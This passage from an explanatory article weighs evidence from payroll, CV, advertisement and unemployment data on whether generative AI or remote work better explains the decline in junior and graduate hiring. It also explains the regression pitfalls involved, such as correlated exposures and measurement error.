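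The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but mostly because the workforce had shrunk. An industry that hires 100 people a year for a staff of 1,000 has a hiring rate of 10%. If the staff shrinks to 880, hiring 88 people brings the rate back to 10%, even though the industry is hiring 12 fewer people a year.

Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. The timing helps to date the change, but few companies were using AI then, which makes it a less obvious cause. Employers may have paused hiring because they expected AI to improve, but an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues offers little support for this. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to think it could automate more office work, but they did not change their hiring plans accordingly. Tucker also found signs that trends in employment and hiring had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

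The unemployment claims that Frank and colleagues studied show a different pattern. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than others, and the pandemic widened this gap. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the exposed workers' risk stabilised after the release instead of rising faster. However, these records are a poor test of the Stanford finding because people looking for their first job, such as new graduates, generally cannot claim and so do not appear in them.

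Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million profiles from the networking site LinkedIn. For each month, they compared a graduating class's share of new jobs in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with its share of all new jobs. If the class of 2022 took 20% of all jobs started in a month but only 15% of those in the exposed occupations, the gap is (15 − 20) / 20, or −25%. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than the classes of 2013 to 2020 did at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. The 2022 class was also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broad slump in graduate hiring.

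Their work shows how recent data can mislead. At first, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the profiles ended in December 2024, so the researchers had followed the newest graduates for less time than earlier ones. When they counted only first jobs that started within a year of graduation, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had found work faster than their classmates, as earlier graduates had.

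Frank and colleagues reply that the gap in the Stanford study grows gradually rather than opening abruptly in November 2022, and that it shrinks once education is taken into account. Both features fit their view that graduates' prospects were already worsening. They do not rule out AI as an additional cause from 2024, which is also when the Stanford estimates with firm-level controls become significant.

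### Evidence from other countries

In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked detailed records of workers and employers and found that AI's effect on earnings and hours was almost exactly zero, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report. Employment of young Danes in jobs exposed to AI fell, but Humlum and Vestergaard's difference-in-differences analysis indicated that AI was not the reason. Frank and colleagues cite a later round of the research, in which nearly everyone at workplaces that supported chatbots used them, again with no measurable effect on earnings.

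The French evidence is less settled. In June 2026 the French Treasury concluded that it was too early to determine AI's overall effect on jobs, partly because firms still used it only modestly. It noted that growth in young people's employment appeared to be slowing, which may be linked to AI, but also that some companies blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mostly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

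Denmark and France do not provide an independent test of the cause, because ChatGPT became available in both at about the same time as in the United States and European central banks also raised interest rates in 2022. A country where interest rates stayed low while companies adopted AI would be more informative, as would one where companies adopted it late.

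## Testing remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, which also moved to remote work in 2020. If employers are reluctant to hire beginners they rarely see, that reluctance will look like an effect of AI when AI-exposed jobs are compared with other jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work predicted the decline in junior hiring better than AI exposure did. The Stanford researchers then ran nearly the same test on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result.

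### Why employers might avoid remote beginners

A beginner takes up a senior colleague's time and produces little at first, so much of the reason to hire one is the experienced worker they may become. Lambert and Schindler express this as

value of a junior = (p + λS) / (r + λ + q)

where p is the yearly profit from a junior after pay and supervision, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, S is the value of a senior to the firm, r is the discount rate and q is the rate at which juniors leave. Remote work could make supervision harder, which lowers p, and slow down learning, which lowers λ. Here is an example with invented figures.

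| | In the office | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from a junior (p) | $5,000 | $0 |
| Juniors who become seniors each year (λ) | 25% | 20% |
| Discounting and departures (r + q) | 25% | 25% |
| Value of a senior (S) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of a junior | $60,000 | $44,000 |

In the model, a firm hires juniors in proportion to their value. A firm that used to hire 200 juniors and 100 seniors a year would now hire about 148 juniors, and the junior share of its hires would drop from 67% to 60%. In the full model, supervision also takes up seniors' time, which makes them more valuable and lowers the junior share further.

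AI could also reduce the junior share by doing the simple tasks that juniors are paid for, so that share alone is not enough to tell whether remote work or AI is responsible.

### Each exposure alone, then both together

Lambert and Schindler gave each occupation two scores. The AI score is the one the Stanford researchers used. The remote score is the share of the occupation's job advertisements in 2021–22 that offered remote work, as identified by Hansen and colleagues' language model. Software developers, accountants and management consultants rank near the top on both scores, while electricians and cleaners rank near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

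The hiring data come from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online CVs, mostly from LinkedIn. It sorts jobs into seven seniority levels based on job title and the worker's earlier career, and Lambert and Schindler called the bottom two levels junior. The advertisements come from Lightcast, and the outcome is the share in which employers ask for three years' experience or less. About 55% of US advertisements and 80% of Australian ones do not mention experience. The researchers reweighted the rest to compensate, which works only if employers who don't mention experience want the same amount as similar employers who do.

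They then compared 2023–2025 with 2017–2019 in a difference-in-differences regression:

junior shareᵢₜ = cellᵢ + periodₜ + β × remoteᵢ × afterₜ + γ × AIᵢ × afterₜ + errorᵢₜ

A cell is either an occupation in one state or a broad occupation within one firm. β and γ are the changes, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Change in points | Remote alone | AI alone | Remote, with AI included | AI, with remote included |
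|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state | −1.69 | −1.34 | −1.42 | −0.41 |
| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.88 | −1.59 | −1.57 | −0.45 |
| Advertisements for beginners, by state | −1.04 | −0.63 | −1.12 | +0.11 |
| Advertisements for beginners, by firm | −1.29 | −1.03 | −1.17 | −0.15 |

Each score predicts a clear decline on its own. When the regression includes both, the remote-work estimate hardly changes, and none of the AI estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

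Carpenters and financial analysts are roughly two standard deviations apart. Either score alone predicts that, by 2025, the junior share of hires had fallen 4–5 percentage points more for analysts than for carpenters. That difference is equivalent to about one in 20 new analyst jobs going to a more senior recruit instead of a junior one.

### What a regression can separate

A regression can separate the effects of two causes only by using cases where one occurs without the other. Suppose there are 100 occupations of equal size.

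| Occupations | Number | Change in junior share |
|---|---|---|
| High remote, high AI | 45 | −5 |
| High remote, low AI | 5 | −4 |
| Low remote, high AI | 5 | −1 |
| Low remote, low AI | 45 | 0 |

The correlation between remote work exposure and AI exposure is 0.8. Comparing occupations by remote work alone gives a gap of 4.8 points, and comparing them by AI alone gives 4.2, so both look important. A regression that includes both gives coefficients of −4 for remote work and −1 for AI, and it fits all four rows exactly.

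That result depends on the ten occupations in the middle rows. If their two outcomes were swapped, the separate comparisons would barely change, but the joint estimates would become −4 for AI and −1 for remote work. Strong correlation also makes the estimates less precise, in this example multiplying the variance of each by 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or 2.8. Lambert and Schindler found that this factor was at most 2.4 in their main joint regressions, so they had enough data to separate the two scores. But the few occupations that separate them may not be typical.

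Office and administrative support matters most among these groups because it includes receptionists and clerks, whose work is exposed to AI but often done on site. When Lambert and Schindler left the group out, the firm-level AI estimate for hires grew from −0.45 to −1.03 and became significant, while the remote-work estimate shrank from −1.57 to −1.14. Without clerical jobs, AI exposure and remote work explain hires about equally well. Leaving out any other group made much less difference.

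The choice of outcome may explain why clerical jobs count as evidence against the AI explanation. Suppose employers hired 1,000 receptionists a year, 950 of them juniors, and AI then cut all hiring by 30%. They would hire 665 juniors out of 700, and the junior share would still be 95%. Lambert and Schindler note that their findings concern only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors. A test based on shares can miss job losses in occupations where nearly all hires are junior.

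### When one score is less accurate than the other

Errors in one score can also shift its effect onto the other. If AI exposure is measured badly and remote work is measured well, the regression attributes part of AI's effect to remote work, because the two are correlated and the remote score acts as a proxy for AI exposure.

Suppose AI is the only cause, with a true effect of B points per standard deviation. Let r be the correlation between the two scores as measured, and R the share of the variation in the AI score that is accurate. If the errors are random, the regression finds

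remote estimate = B × r(1 − R) / [√R × (1 − r²)]

AI estimate = B × (R − r²) / [√R × (1 − r²)]

With B = −2 and r = 0.7, close to the correlation in the real data, the estimates are as follows.

| Accurate share of the AI score | Remote estimate | AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −2.0 |
| 80% | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| 60% | −1.4 | −0.6 |

In the last row, remote work seems to be the main cause although it has no effect. The numbers there are close to Lambert and Schindler's state-level estimates of −1.42 and −0.41, but this does not show that their result is an error. For their result to arise this way, true AI exposure and remote work would need a correlation of about 0.9, which may be too high to be plausible.

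Lambert and Schindler ran simulations to check for this problem and concluded it was very unlikely. Even with an AI score that was half noise, remote work wrongly came out as the dominant cause in only 4.8% of runs. But they created the noisy score by adding random errors to the existing one, which lowered its correlation with remote work from about 0.7 to 0.5. The existing score already has a correlation of about 0.7 with whatever errors it contains, so the simulations understate the risk.

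The AI score is likely to contain more error because it rates what language models could do, while the remote score counts what employers offered. Lambert and Schindler also tried Dingel and Neiman's rating of which jobs people could do from home, which allows a fairer comparison. These are their firm-level estimates for the junior share of hires, from a version of the regression that also lets the two effects interact.

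| Remote score | AI score | Remote estimate | AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote jobs advertised | Eloundou and colleagues (main score) | −1.57 | −0.51 |
| Remote jobs advertised | Felten and colleagues | −1.36 | −0.88 |
| Remote jobs advertised | Anthropic's usage index | −1.82 | −0.13 |
| Could be done at home | Eloundou and colleagues (main score) | −1.22 | −1.23 |
| Could be done at home | Felten and colleagues | −0.89 | −1.57 |
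| Could be done at home | Anthropic's usage index | −1.70 | −0.60 |

The estimate for remote work is significant in every row, so the evidence that remote work matters is fairly solid. The evidence that AI's effect disappears is much weaker, because that result depends on which scores the researcher picks.

The researchers also used the three AI scores to correct one another's errors, assuming those errors are unrelated. The corrected AI estimate for hires was −0.81 for the main score, −0.10 for Felten's and −2.64 for Anthropic's. These estimates vary too widely for the correction to settle the matter.

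### When the decline began

In a 2026 newsletter post, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the timing favours remote work. He reads Lambert and Schindler's chart as showing that the junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022 and was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out that November. He adds that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024.

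Lambert and Schindler read the same chart differently. They describe a dip in the share in 2020–21, then a downward break from late 2022 that eventually left it 8–11 points below its 2019 level. On either reading, some of the decline came before AI could have had much effect.

But remote work is only one possible explanation for an early decline. Employers sent staff home in spring 2020, two years before the decline Deming describes. Interest rates also started to rise in early 2022, when workers were changing jobs at a record pace, which may have led firms to recruit experienced people from one another. Lambert and Schindler suggest that remote work affected hiring with a delay, as emergency arrangements became permanent.

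Remote work explains the later years less well. The share of advertisements offering it was broadly stable after 2022, according to Lambert and Schindler, yet the estimated gap in junior hiring kept growing. A difference of two standard deviations in remote exposure was associated with a fall of about 3.5 points on average over 2023–2025, and 4–5 points by 2025. A stable level of remote work could still have a growing effect if firms were slow to change their hiring. AI use, by contrast, roughly tripled in the two years after early 2023, according to the Census Bureau's business survey.

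### The same test on payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the state-level regression to ADP's data, using the same two scores and baseline year. This table shows the change in the junior share of hires between 2019 and 2025 for each standard deviation of exposure.

| Change in points | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

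Here the AI estimate grows when the regression includes remote work, and remote work no longer predicts any decline. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the different samples, since the regressions are identical. However, they also changed the outcome by defining juniors by age, while Revelio's categories reflect job titles and experience.

The two definitions of "junior", by job title and by age, cover quite different people. In Revelio's data, 67% of US hires in 2019 were junior, so the category must include many people well into their careers. A 45-year-old in an entry-level office job is junior by title but not by age, and a 24-year-old hired as a manager is the reverse. If remote employers prefer experienced staff while AI mainly replaces the work of recent graduates, both studies' findings could be correct for the groups they measured.

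The payroll version has its own weakness. In the joint regression, the AI estimate for 2018 is a statistically significant −0.59 relative to 2019. Language models cannot have affected hiring in 2018, so something else can move the estimate by more than half a point. The estimates for 2023 and 2024, −0.98 and −0.85, are not much larger in magnitude, and only the 2025 estimate is.

The Stanford evidence on employment, as opposed to hiring shares, also holds up when the researchers control for remote work. The 18-point gap between the most and least exposed jobs for workers aged 22–25 shrinks to 15 points with Lambert and Schindler's remote score and 17 points with Dingel and Neiman's. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Remote work cannot easily explain this difference.

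### Unemployment among young graduates

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) uses the CPS to compare unemployment, rather than hiring, among college graduates under 29 and older graduates. Unemployment among the younger graduates rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while among older graduates it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%.

The rise in young graduates' unemployment was concentrated in "remotable" jobs, which people could do from home. In those jobs, it rose by almost 1 percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24. In other jobs, such as mechanical engineering, the gap between young and old widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The researchers estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment.

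The researchers call their 64% estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Such a calculation would multiply the extra rise in unemployment in remotable jobs by the share of young graduates who hold them. If 40% of young graduates had remotable jobs and unemployment in those jobs rose by 1 point more than elsewhere, those jobs would account for 0.4 points of a 0.6-point increase, or two-thirds. This method attributes the whole extra rise to remote work, although many remotable jobs are also exposed to AI. The researchers report that the pattern persists when they hold AI exposure constant, but they do not state in their post how much of the 64% remains.

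Their evidence from a single Fortune 500 company is more convincing. Software engineers there received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and young engineers lost the most when they were apart. While the offices were closed, the company hired fewer inexperienced people. When they reopened, it went back to hiring them, except on teams spread across several locations, where it kept choosing experienced staff.

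This comparison largely avoids the problem of correlated exposures. The teams belonged to one company and did similar work, so AI should have affected them about equally, and the company's interest costs were the same for all of them. But the comparison covers only one occupation at one firm. Commenters on the post suggested that some of the pattern arises because experienced workers want remote jobs and leave when a company orders them back to the office. If so, the juniors hired after the reopening may have replaced them.

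### Remote work as preparation for AI

Deming doubts that researchers should treat remote work and AI as rival explanations, and thinks they worked in sequence. Entry-level office jobs used to combine routine tasks with an apprenticeship, and remote work weakened the apprenticeship. It also let firms recruit experienced people from much further away. In 2019, under 4% of all workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, while over 12% of new hires now do.

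Remote work also forced companies to record more of their routines in support tickets, shared documents and chat threads. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which standardised cargo so that cranes could move it. Once office tasks were recorded digitally, AI could take over more of them.

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) offers some evidence from job advertisements that firms which took up remote work during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in generative AI. This complicates one of Lambert and Schindler's main tests. They compared firms that had advertised any remote jobs in 2021–22 with firms that had not but were similarly exposed to AI, and found that the junior share of hires later fell by 1.0–1.3 percentage points more at the remote firms. They had no data on whether the firms used AI.

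Suppose AI lowers the junior share by 5 points at firms that adopt it, and 40% of remote firms adopt it but only 20% of the others. AI would then make the junior share (0.4 − 0.2) × 5 = 1 point lower on average at remote firms than at the others. That is about the gap that Lambert and Schindler found, and remote work would have caused it only by encouraging firms to adopt AI.

If Deming is right, AI exposure should do the most damage in the occupations where remote work spread furthest. Lambert and Schindler's regression can test this with a term that multiplies the scores for AI exposure and remote work, and the term's coefficient should be negative. The coefficient was +0.66 at state level and −0.01 at firm level for the junior share of hires, and close to zero for advertisements.

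The positive interaction means that AI exposure was linked to a larger decline in jobs with little remote work. At one standard deviation below the average remote score, the AI estimate is 0.04 − 0.66, or about −0.6 points. At one above, it is about +0.7. This agrees with the Stanford finding on tellers and receptionists and counts against Deming's account for hiring up to 2025. This is not a strong test, because most of the interaction terms were not significant when the researchers used other scores. Deming also considers the release of the coding agent Claude Code in May 2025 a better starting point for AI's effects than the release of ChatGPT, and Lambert and Schindler's data end that year.

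### Data that could separate the two

The easiest step would be to apply both definitions of a junior worker to both datasets. Researchers could estimate ages in Revelio's data from graduation years and infer seniority in ADP's data from job titles. If the results then agreed, the different definitions would explain the conflict. If they still disagreed, the cause would be the difference between LinkedIn users and the staff of ADP's clients.

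To find out which explanation is correct, researchers would need records of what firms did, not exposure scores. Lambert and Schindler could observe remote work at individual firms but found no measure of AI use with similar coverage. Spending on AI software is one possible measure, since some business payment card providers already track it. If researchers linked it to payrolls and each firm's remote work policy, they could compare firms that differ in AI use but not in remote work, or the reverse.

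| Firm | If remote work is the cause | If AI is the cause | If AI does harm mainly where staff are remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls staff to the office, keeps using AI | Junior hiring recovers | Stays low | Recovers |
| Stays remote, never adopts AI | Stays low | Stays near normal | Falls less than at remote firms with AI |
| Always on site, adopts AI | Stays near normal | Falls | Falls little |

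Return-to-office orders are especially useful because they reverse the shift to remote work but leave AI in place. Researchers should count the juniors a firm hires as well as their share of all hires, since the share also rises if the firm stops recruiting experienced people. They should also record when each firm announced its order and when it adopted AI, because a company short of money might recall its staff, buy AI software and stop hiring graduates in the same year.
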